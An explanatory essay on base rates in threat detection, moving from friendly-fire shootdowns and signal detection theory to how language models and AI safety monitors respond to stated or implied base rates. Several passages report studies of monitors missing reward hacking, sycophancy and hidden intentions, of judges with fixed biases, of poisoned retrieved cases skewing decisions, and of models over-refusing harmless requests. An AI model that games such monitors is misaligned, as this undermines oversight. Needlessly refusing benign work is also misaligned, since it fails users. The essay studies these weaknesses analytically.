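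Even a 5% probability that a contact is a missile can justify firing, because a cruise missile can kill far more people than the two in a jet. If failing to stop a missile is more than 20 times as bad as shooting at a friendly aircraft, the rule for setting a threshold favours firing even when the crew knows that IFF is out and jets are still flying. But that rule assumes the crew must either fire or do nothing, and the investigators thought the crew could also have checked. According to the findings quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting.

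The investigators spread the blame beyond the captain. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. At 23:25 a military lawyer with the group's staff noticed that the supposed missile was showing as a friendly track. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of firing, the officer who could have overruled the cruiser gave no order to cease fire. Nobody above the ship in the chain of command knew how often its IFF was failing, because the crew hadn't reported the faults.

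The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. Much of the 152-page report is redacted, so outsiders can't check how the investigators weighed the faulty equipment against the crew's decisions.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Much less is public about the loss of the three F-15Es. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement issued the day after the loss (US time), attributes it to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement gives no reason for the mistake and says the cause was under investigation.

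Two days later The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial accounts of the incident, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. TWZ (2026) could not confirm this, but thought the damage to one jet and the survival of all six people suggested small missiles fired from behind. The report does not necessarily contradict CENTCOM, since "air defenses" can include fighters.

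Neither account explains what the Kuwaiti pilot or battery saw, whether the F-15Es answered IFF queries, or how much of the identification was automatic. The accounts therefore cannot show whether the error came from the prior or the evidence. A wave of drones is weak evidence about whether a fighter is hostile, but Iranian aircraft were also attacking, so the Kuwaitis had some reason to expect enemy jets. If one pilot shot down all three F-15Es, the losses probably came from one misidentification rather than three.

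On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that another American aircraft targeted the F-16 by mistake (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*), and a full investigation is under way.

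### How often does this happen?

These cases cannot show whether expecting an attack makes a crew more likely to shoot down the wrong aircraft. Every crew described here was expecting an attack, but so were crews that made no such mistake. Investigators study mistaken shootdowns but rarely study attacks in which the crew made no mistakes, so anything common in wartime will appear in their inquiries, whether or not it makes mistakes more likely.

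At 11 failures a day, the Gettysburg's IFF failed about 77 times in the week before the shooting, but the ship fired on friendly jets on only one night. The failures were probably necessary for the mistake, but nearly all of them did no visible harm. Concluding from the inquiry that an IFF failure usually leads to a shootdown would be a form of the base-rate fallacy, because it confuses how often accidents involve a failure with how often failures lead to an accident.

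Near misses are also easy to overlook. Business Insider reported that a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American drone in February 2024, and that the missiles failed to reach it only because of a technical fault. CENTCOM's first statement about the Gettysburg mentioned the jet that the ship had shot down, but not the second jet, which it had narrowly missed, or the third, which it had targeted.

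On the night of the accident, the Truman group reportedly shot down five aircraft, drones and missiles, of which four (80%) were real threats. A rough estimate of the same share is possible for the Red Sea since October 2023. According to a chart in the investigation, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in that period. If the Navy had shot down one real threat in each of 200 attacks and only one friendly aircraft in the whole period, the share would be 99.5%. The true share could be lower, since some attacks may have missed without anyone firing at them, or higher, since some involved several missiles or drones.

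Even that count gives only a loose estimate of the risk, because one such accident in 200 attacks is compatible with a long-run rate from about 1 in 36 to 1 in 8,000. Comparing it directly with the Patriots' one loss per 20,500 friendly flights would require the number of friendly flights over the Red Sea. The Navy could learn more by reviewing a random sample of nights when its ships came under attack and no such accident happened, and counting how often IFF was down, how often crews lost track of friendly jets, and how often someone spoke up in time.

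## How does expecting a threat change what people and language models report?

People who expect a threat usually report one on weaker evidence. This is the right response if threats have become more common. But expecting a threat can also change how people perceive the evidence. Investigators gave this explanation for why an operator on USS Vincennes reported that an airliner was descending when it was climbing.

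In most experiments on people, expectation moves the threshold for reporting a target but leaves people about as good as before at telling targets from harmless cases. Language models also report something more readily when told in a prompt that it is common, but some react far too little and others far too much. There is less evidence about AI monitors. Researchers have measured how instructions, training and context change monitors' errors, but in the experiments described here they never told a monitor how common wrongdoing was and then checked its verdicts.

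### Telling a lower threshold from a misreading

Signal detection theory, the source of the earlier rule for setting thresholds, measures each effect separately. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between threats and harmless cases on the observer's scale of evidence. (Doctors use the word for the detection rate instead.) The *criterion*, written c, is where the observer's threshold sits on that scale. It is zero when the threshold is midway between the two groups, negative when the observer is quick to report a threat and positive when reluctant.

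d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The first two rows of the table are the strict and lenient mammogram readings from the earlier illustration by Swets and colleagues. The third row is an invented example of a distracted reader.

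| Reader | Detection rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Distracted | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

The lenient reader has lowered the threshold for flagging cancer but still tells cancer from healthy tissue almost exactly as well as the strict reader. The distracted reader is worse at telling them apart, flagging as many healthy women as the lenient reader but catching no more cancers than the strict one. An operator who stops checking altitude because a track is "obviously" a fighter would likewise become worse at telling fighters from other aircraft.

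Even if d′ stays the same, the expectation may have changed how the observer reads the evidence. Suppose a warning makes every radar track look 100 times as suspicious, whether it is an attacker or an airliner. The distance between the two groups stays the same, so an experiment would record only a change in criterion. To detect the change in how the evidence is read, the experimenter has to check whether the criterion moved by the right amount. In the standard version of the theory, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is e raised to the power d′ × c. If the consequences of each decision stay the same, that ratio should fall by the same factor as the prior odds rise. A larger fall suggests that the observer has counted the warning twice, once in the prior odds and again in the evidence.

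### Rare targets

Most of the evidence on people concerns rare targets rather than a surge of them. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so nearly all the tissue radiologists examine is healthy. When Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts this result and lists later experiments that found the same effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

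People in Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of targets when targets were rare, but an observer trying to make as few errors as possible might have missed even more. Suppose that people were unbiased when half the displays had a target, missing 7% of targets and raising false alarms on 7% of the other displays, and that their sensitivity never changed. Their sensitivity would then be about 2.95. When the odds of a target fell by a factor of 99, an observer who adjusted fully would have missed 53% of targets and raised very few false alarms. A 30% miss rate is what full adjustment to a drop of only about 17-fold would produce. Under these assumptions, people adjusted in the right direction but much less than they needed to in order to minimize errors. Their adjustment would be right if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm.

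*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of people's performance when targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) and when they made up about half. People's criterion for reporting a target was stricter when targets were rare by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, and the interval included zero. The standard deviations reflect how much people differ from each other, so we can't tell from the 1.80 whether the shift was larger or smaller than the change in prevalence justified.

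The true average may be lower. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which often happens when researchers publish striking results but not weak ones. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked the necessary data. In most of the rare-target conditions, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, while real screening for cancer or weapons involves rates well below 1%.

A stricter criterion for reporting a target may not fully explain why people miss more targets when they are rare, because it should also reduce false alarms. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports four experiments in which people missed more targets when they were rare but raised no fewer false alarms, although there were only one to six false alarms per session. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with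 targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

Training and effort have done little to remove the effect. Even radiologists and airport screeners show it, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which tests a laboratory version of planting fake threats among real cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and working in pairs. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Both would be expected to rise if the remedy moved the threshold for reporting a target back without making people better at seeing it.

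### When people widen the concept

One well-known set of experiments found the opposite shift. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters began to make blue dots rarer for some of the students, and those students started to call dots blue that they had earlier rejected as purple. The students who saw a steady mix did not change how they judged the dots.

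The effect persisted even when the experimenters told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, or paid them to be consistent. People also judged more of the neutral faces to be threats when threatening faces became rare in a series of 800. When unethical proposals became rare in a series of 240, people playing the part of an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

This shift in judgment is an error whatever the base rate. A base rate helps when the truth is hidden, but the dot's colour is in plain view, and the meaning of "blue" should not depend on earlier dots. The version most relevant to threat detection may be the one in which blue dots became *more* common and people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. If watchers of real threats behaved the same way, they would overlook ambiguous attacks during a surge and mistake harmless activity for attacks in the calm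 after it.

Whether people become more lenient or stricter depends largely on feedback. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment online with 60 people, 51 of whom gave usable data. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% partway through. Without feedback, people came to count more shades as blue, as Levari's students had. When the program told them after each dot whether they were right, the same people came to count fewer shades as blue. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions.

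Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady based on what they can see. In their account, people without feedback notice that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift towards strictness in experiments that gave feedback after every trial.

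The widening effect has been less reliable than the narrowing one. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, and the effect appeared only in those who had not already done a round with feedback. In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people used an app to judge whether pictures of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Without feedback, they leaned towards reporting more melanomas when these were rare, but the shift was not statistically significant. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Caruso and colleagues tested experts and novices on images of blood. People became much stricter when they received feedback, but neither group's criterion moved significantly without it.

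These findings are hard to apply to air-defence crews. In peacetime, crews may track thousands of aircraft without anyone confirming what each one was, which resembles the condition without feedback, but even one attack gives them feedback they can't ignore. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer, even though cancers were rare. The missed attack on USS Stark may likewise have made crews on later ships too ready to report threats.

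What people are told at the start influences them more when they get no feedback. *Great expectations* reports that a small difference in initial instructions, which led one group to expect more targets than the other, changed how people searched and how often they clicked on harmless items.

### How fast do people adjust?

People adjust within tens or hundreds of decisions, and the adjustment persists after the conditions that caused it change. In Wolfe's skin experiment, each block had only 80 images, of which either 20% or 50% showed melanoma. With full feedback, a 20% block made people less willing to report melanoma in the next block, and a 50% block made them more willing. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the next one. Lyu and colleagues saw the same carry-over when people went from a round with feedback to one without.

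Levari and colleagues found that a sudden drop in blue dots changed people's judgements just as a gradual one did. But all of these experiments compare averages over long runs of trials, so they don't show how someone judges the fifth or tenth case after a change. Laboratory observers make hundreds of decisions in an hour, while the crew of the Gettysburg had about two minutes. The crew's beliefs about how common missiles and friendly aircraft were also came from reports and recent events rather than from a long run of answers marked right or wrong.

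### Common foes and rare friends

A baggage screener has to find a rare threat among harmless bags. Soldiers in a firefight may have the reverse problem: most of the figures they see are enemies, and they risk shooting the rare one who is not. Psychologists study this with the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which people press a key for almost every stimulus and must hold back when a rare one appears. William Helton and colleagues have applied the idea to simulated shooting, in which people must hold fire when a rare friend appears among the foes.

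People often press the key when they should not, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation, *perceptual decoupling*, is that their attention has drifted and they never registered what the stimulus was, which would reduce sensitivity. The other, which Helton's group calls "trigger happiness", is that they have adopted a lenient criterion and are so ready to respond that they do so on almost any evidence.

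Making people wait before they respond cannot settle the argument by itself, because a delay could help either by restraining a hasty response or by giving a distracted person time to notice the stimulus. In *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) discuss a design that removes the second possibility. The stimulus appears only for as long as people need to recognise it, and a patterned mask then replaces it, so someone who was not paying attention gains nothing by waiting. As the title indicates, they favour trigger happiness as the explanation.

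That would be fairly good news for preventing fratricide, because it is easier to change a threshold than to improve people's perception. But pressing a key in a laboratory is very different from firing a weapon. *Examining cognition in action* compared soldiers' results on the key-pressing task with their results in a simulated shoot/don't-shoot drill, on the assumption that both depend on holding back a habitual response. *Heart rate of fire*, which used realistic shooting scenarios, reports false alarms in about 20% of scenarios that called for shooting and about the same share of those that did not. In scenarios where a person's hostility could change, the figure was about 6%. Neither paper isolates the effect of how common foes are, so applying the key-press findings to friendly fire relies largely on analogy.

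### Relying on an automated aid

Operators of modern weapons and security systems usually review what a machine has already labelled, and they can fall into *automation bias*, the habit of accepting an automated aid's output without checking it enough.

Some deference to a good aid is rational. If 98% of an aid's alarms are correct, the odds that any one of them is right are 49 to 1, and an operator who thinks both kinds of error equally bad should override an alarm only when other evidence favours "harmless" by more than 49 to 1. Deference becomes a problem when the operator's estimate of the aid's precision is out of date. Patriot's record in 2003 gave odds of only 4.5 to 1, but crews who had learned to trust the system without question would have needed much stronger evidence than that to hold fire.

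The experiments on rare targets suggest a second problem, which is that operators may miss a good aid's mistakes because those mistakes are themselves rare. If an aid is right 98% of the time, its errors have a prevalence of 2%, which is within the range where people miss a great many targets. Immediate feedback could make this worse, because it would show the operator that the aid was right in nearly every case. But this is an inference from experiments in which people searched without such an aid. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that shape the low-prevalence effect, but did not analyse either. A direct test would give trained operators the same aid, vary how often its alarms were correct, and count how many of its errors they caught.

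### Do language models neglect base rates?

Early evidence suggested that language models, like people, neglect base rates. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 did so about as often as people do. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran more than 5,000 trials with two later models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also performed close to the human level. The models then criticised, more than people do, the competence and morality of a fictional person who had used base rates in the same task.

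Newer models can do the arithmetic when the numbers are plainly stated. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on new problems like the medical test in the first section. In one version, the test caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. At base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, the chance that a flagged case was real was therefore 8%, 50% and 79%. The models' errors were so small that Jhang dropped the planned tests for base-rate neglect.

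Problems written as stories were harder for small models. In a pilot, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and the open model Qwen3-8B by 30, though each average comes from only four problems. Asking GPT-4o mini for five weighted guesses instead of one raised its average error to 19 points.

A monitor reading an AI agent's log has to judge how suspicious the log looks as well as apply Bayes' rule, and it isn't given the error rates that a textbook problem would provide. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied a task closer to this. Six small open models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and the prompt stated that AI had written either 20% or 80% of them. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds that a text is by AI by 16, so a model that used the figure correctly and changed nothing else would multiply its odds for every text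 by 16.

| Model | Typical change in the model's odds |
|---|---|
| Correct use of the stated share | × 16 |
| Six base models, before training as assistants | × 1.2 to × 4 |
| Five of the six after training as assistants | × 39 to × 56,000 |
| The sixth, OLMo 3 Think | × 3.4 |

Training models to be assistants thus caused those in five of the six families to go from using the base rate too little to using it too much. The result also depended on wording. For one trained model, Gemma 3 4B, stating the human share before the AI share reduced the factor from about 42,000 to about 270.

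The largest factors exaggerate the base rate's effect on the models, because training made their odds more extreme generally, including the differences in odds between texts. Relative to those differences, the stated base rate gained weight in most of the models but not all. As with people, the instruction mainly moved the criterion, which shifted in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the prompt. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

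A monitor that reacted threefold or a thousandfold to a sixteenfold change would have a serious fault. But the models in this experiment had at most 12 billion parameters, and many did no better than chance at the task. The experiment is therefore a reason to test monitors for the same fault, not evidence that they have it.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

Some AI models refuse harmless requests because of a single word. For example, a model may refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process, which means stopping a running program. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) summarises research that traces such refusals to models giving too much weight to words that look harmful. It also measures how strongly individual words push a model towards refusing.

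In terms of Bayes' rule, the model applies a likelihood ratio learned from its training examples where that ratio no longer holds. Suppose "kill" appears in 20% of the harmful requests in the training data and 1% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 20. If the model is then used by programmers whose harmless questions contain the word 10% of the time, and it still appears in 20% of harmful requests, the correct ratio is 2. A prior that is too high, perhaps because the training set contained many harmful requests, would produce similar refusals.

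The best-known tests no longer reveal many needless refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found that the models had little room left to improve on the classic tests. The models may have really improved, or developers may have trained them on the kinds of trick these tests contain.

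A low refusal rate is also ambiguous, because a model that answers everything never refuses a harmless request. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research questions, therefore adds 15 prompts that a model ought to refuse. Testers can use both kinds of prompt to distinguish a model that detects danger from one that is just permissive. However, these results concern whether a model answers a user, and a separate monitor could behave quite differently.

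### Safety judges and monitors

Companies often use a language model as a judge to decide whether a request or an answer breaks a safety policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 such judges follow the policy in their instructions. One altered policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%. Removing the standard policy from the instructions made almost no difference to accuracy.

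The judges understood the instructions. When the researchers called the two categories "1" and "2" and didn't mention safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. Most could also follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Their resistance to changing their verdicts seems to come from what they learned in training about the word "unsafe".

Alloula and colleagues call this a rigid prior, but it is mainly a fixed idea of what counts as a threat, not of how common threats are. Levari's students did the opposite, letting their concept drift when they had reason to keep it fixed. The safety judges also nearly ignored a new definition, whereas most of the trained models in Laubrock's authorship task overreacted to a new base rate. These two experiments give no reliable basis for predicting what a safety monitor would do if its instructions warned of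 a wave of attacks.

The most direct evidence on monitors comes from *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well 22 language models detect misbehaviour in 3,010 samples of other models' work. The misbehaviour included insecure code, answers bent to please the user, and tricks to pass a test without doing the task. Each bad sample had a harmless counterpart, so the base rate was 50%. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). This suggests that the models differ in their threshold for flagging misbehaviour as well as in ability.

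When Yang and colleagues asked monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer outright safety violations but raised many more false alarms. The researchers think that asking for evidence encourages a monitor to read too much into a harmless passage. The request seems to have had a similar effect, on a small scale, to telling a monitor to expect wrongdoing, although the instructions never mentioned how common wrongdoing was.

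Training had larger effects. The researchers trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, on different sets of examples. After training on insecure code, the share of insecure code it missed fell from 59% to zero, and it wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless samples. But it missed 86% of the cases in which a model had cheated on a coding task. When trained instead on answers slanted to please the user, it missed very little of any kind but wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless samples, depending on the category. A company that saw only the first version's results on insecure code, or only the second version's miss rates, would think it had an excellent monitor.

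A warning about a particular kind of threat may help more than a vague one. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested how well language-model judges find hidden intentions in other models' answers. When the judges did not know which category of intention to look for, the share of cases that OpenAI's o3 missed rose from 22% to 52%, and Claude Opus 4's false-positive rate rose from 15% to 66%. Knowing what to look for is different from knowing how often it occurs, so this result does not show how a judge would react to news of a surge.

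Models can also pick up a base rate without being told it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to find the harmful sentences in a long prompt, with 5% to 50% of the text being harmful. As that share rose, the models caught more of the harmful sentences but also leaned towards predicting harm, and became worse at recognising harmless ones. The lean may be reasonable, since a sentence from an abusive document is more likely to be abusive. But a monitor that reads a log full of alarming but harmless entries, such as those from an authorised security test, might likewise become too ready to flag the next one.

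### Priors that nobody wrote down

A language model may take its expectations from parts of the prompt that nobody thought of as a prior, such as records of past cases. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a model decided whether to approve requests after seeing three similar past cases and their outcomes. The researchers reversed the outcomes of a quarter of the stored cases, choosing the ones that the model was most likely to see. On borderline requests, its decisions shifted by 42 percentage points towards the false outcomes. When a model first judged each old case without seeing the recorded outcome, the shift was only 5 to 10 points.

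These were approval decisions rather than threat detection, but many security tools could work the same way, by showing a model how analysts closed similar alerts. Nearly all of those alerts will be labeled "harmless" after a quiet year, while many will be labeled "attack" after a surge. The model may pick up an old base rate from these examples even if its instructions give a new one.

Other cues can affect a verdict even though they are irrelevant to it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes judges that compared two answers to a question and tended to prefer the one with a recent date or a label attributing it to a human expert. Newer models still show such biases. Across twelve tests of bias in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median judge among five models from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Both experiments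 had judges rate the quality of answers, so the results are only suggestive for monitors.

One person's odd expectation affects the cases that person sees, and a colleague may notice it. A company that runs the same monitor on all its traffic applies the same hidden expectation to every case, much as a fault in the Gettysburg's identification equipment could make every returning jet look hostile. Asking the monitor to explain its verdicts may not reveal that expectation. In *The Silent Judge*, the labels changed the judges' verdicts, but their written explanations never mentioned the labels.

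## Can a detector learn the new base rate while it is changing?

A detector can estimate a new base rate from its own output and adjust to it, without retraining or manual checks of new cases, as long as threats and harmless cases still look as they did before. When threats are rare, the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how accurately the false-positive rate was measured. If threats or harmless cases start to look different, the estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the output. Random audits can expose such errors, but measuring how common a rare threat is requires auditing a great many cases.

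### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Suppose the login program gives each login a probability of being an intrusion. It assumes a prior of 1 in 1,000 and scores one login at 2%. The base rate then rises to 1 in 100. To correct the score, the company first turns 2% into odds, 2 to 98, or 0.0204. It then divides the new prior odds (1 to 99) by the old ones (1 to 999), which gives 10.1. Multiplying 0.0204 by 10.1 gives odds of 0.206, or a probability of 17%.

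This is Elkan's formula from earlier. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a version for any number of classes. The formula multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the class's new prior to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Besides pure label shift, the correction requires the program's probabilities to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of the logins it scores at 2% are intrusions.

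Good calibration is hardest to achieve at the extreme probabilities where decisions about rare threats are made. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) shows that a small error in a probability distorts the likelihood ratio a little near 50% and a lot near 0% or 100%. If a program was trained on equal numbers of intrusions and harmless logins, reporting 51% instead of 50% changes the likelihood ratio by 4%, but reporting 98% instead of 99% halves it, from 99 to 49. Alsulaimawi finds this pattern reassuring because the uncertain cases lie near 50%. But at a prior of 1 in 10,000, the company in the earlier example needed a likelihood ratio of about 100 to lock an account, so its difficult decisions lie near 99%.

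Alsulaimawi also advises checking that the average calibration error is below 5 percentage points. A program that scored every login at 1% when the true figure was 0.1% would pass that check even though its odds were ten times too high.

### Estimating the base rate from the share of alarms

The correction requires the new base rate, which nobody knows during a surge. The share of cases that the detector flags provides a way to estimate it. That share consists of detected threats and false alarms:

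share flagged = detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimate. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of positive tests alone is a bad estimate of prevalence. In the login example, the surge raised the share of logins flagged to 1.94%. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by 94% gives the correct base rate of 1%.

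The estimate becomes fragile when most alarms are false. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 90% flags 0.2% of cases.

| False-positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 0.15% | 0.056% |
| 0.19% | 0.011% |
| 0.2% | 0 |

If the false-positive rate is 0.19% instead of 0.1%, the estimate changes tenfold. The estimate is much less sensitive to errors in the detection rate, and would only double if the detector caught 45% of threats instead of 90%.

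Few tests can measure a false-positive rate that precisely. If a detector raised 10 false alarms on 10,000 harmless cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the base rate could be from about 0.17% down to 0.02%. Running the detector on ordinary traffic and assuming that all of it is harmless would give a bigger sample, but it would count every threat the detector catches as a false alarm. The measured false-positive rate would then equal the share flagged, and the estimated base rate would be zero however many threats there were.

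Pinterest faced the same problem when it began using language models to measure how much of the images and videos viewed on its site breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that if 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest therefore writes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. It also treats a sudden rise as suspect until staff have rechecked the sample, because at such low rates labelling errors mostly push the figure upwards.

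When the share flagged is below the assumed false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, replaces negative estimates with zero. The model's false-positive rate of 3.2% came from three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could be from under 1% to about 9%. An estimate of zero in such a case means the true share is too small for this tool to measure.

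A detector can also miss nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch that contained defects, it flagged nothing. No correction can recover a base rate from a detector that never raises an alarm. Where the judge did flag cases, it caught only about a fifth of the defects, so when it flagged one case in ten, the implied defect rate was between 29% and 56%. More generally, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the detection rate is close to the false-positive rate. If those rates are 30% and 20%, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimate by ten points.

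### Using every score, or every kind of label

The Rogan–Gladen estimate counts all alarms equally, however strong the evidence behind them. Saerens and colleagues proposed an iterative method that uses every case's probability. Starting with the old prior, it corrects each probability for the current prior, then takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next prior, repeating both steps until the prior stops changing. If the prior is too low, the new data will contain more suspicious cases than that prior implies, so the average comes out higher. This approach is called expectation–maximisation, or EM, and it searches for the base rate that makes the new data most probable.

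In the login example, suppose the program gives only two scores, alarm and no alarm, and the prior is 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) when the base rate is already 1 in 100 (1%). The estimates after the first five rounds are 0.019%, 0.035%, 0.064%, 0.11% and 0.20%, so five rounds reach only a fifth of the true rate. The tenth round gives 0.85%, and the estimate eventually settles at 1%. Five rounds were always enough in one experiment by Saerens and colleagues, but they started from a prior of 50%.

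That experiment used a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the iterative method estimated 14.7% on average, and an older method based on error rates estimated 18.1%. Both estimates were biased towards the 50% share in the training data, but using them still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% and 93.1% respectively, close to the 94.0% that the network reached with the true share. Saerens and colleagues tested no share below 10%, and a bias of a few percentage points would be disastrous for a threat with a base rate of 0.1%.

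They also found that correcting for a change that hasn't happened slightly lowers accuracy. They therefore recommend first running a statistical test that compares how well the old and new priors explain the data. The test detected a change in every run that had one and in none of the ten runs that didn't.

The older method uses a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to members of each true class. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed it for modern machine learning in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They measure the matrix on old, labelled data, count the labels the classifier gives to new data, and solve for the mix of classes that would produce those counts. With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The method needs examples of every class and a classifier that can tell the classes apart, but the classifier's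 probabilities need not be calibrated.

Lipton and colleagues give the example of a program that was trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia and flags 5% of patients a few months later. They suspect that the true rate is higher than 5%, because a program with an outdated prior diagnoses the disease too rarely. For example, if the program caught 70% of cases and wrongly flagged 0.05% of other patients, the true rate would be 7.1%.

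*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) treats the iterative and confusion-matrix methods as the two main families. The choice between them depends largely on calibration. The iterative method uses more of the information in well-calibrated probabilities, and *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) reports, in a review of earlier work, that it did better when data were limited. Poorly calibrated probabilities distort its estimates, so a company that has measured its error rates but never checked its probabilities would do better with a confusion matrix.

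### Following a base rate that keeps moving

These methods estimate one base rate for a whole batch of cases, but in a surge the rate may change before the batch is complete. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes the harder problem, in which unlabelled cases arrive a few at a time and the base rate may differ each time. It evaluates a method by its *dynamic regret*, the total extra loss compared with making the best possible decision at every moment.

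Base rate estimates from single logins are very noisy. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 105% for a login the program flags and −1% for one it doesn't. These estimates are correct on average, so averaging them over many logins gives a useful figure. During the surge, 10,000 logins give a base rate of 1%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. In the calm period, even a million logins leave a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, as large as the base rate itself. Averaging over more logins makes the estimate more precise but slower to show a change.

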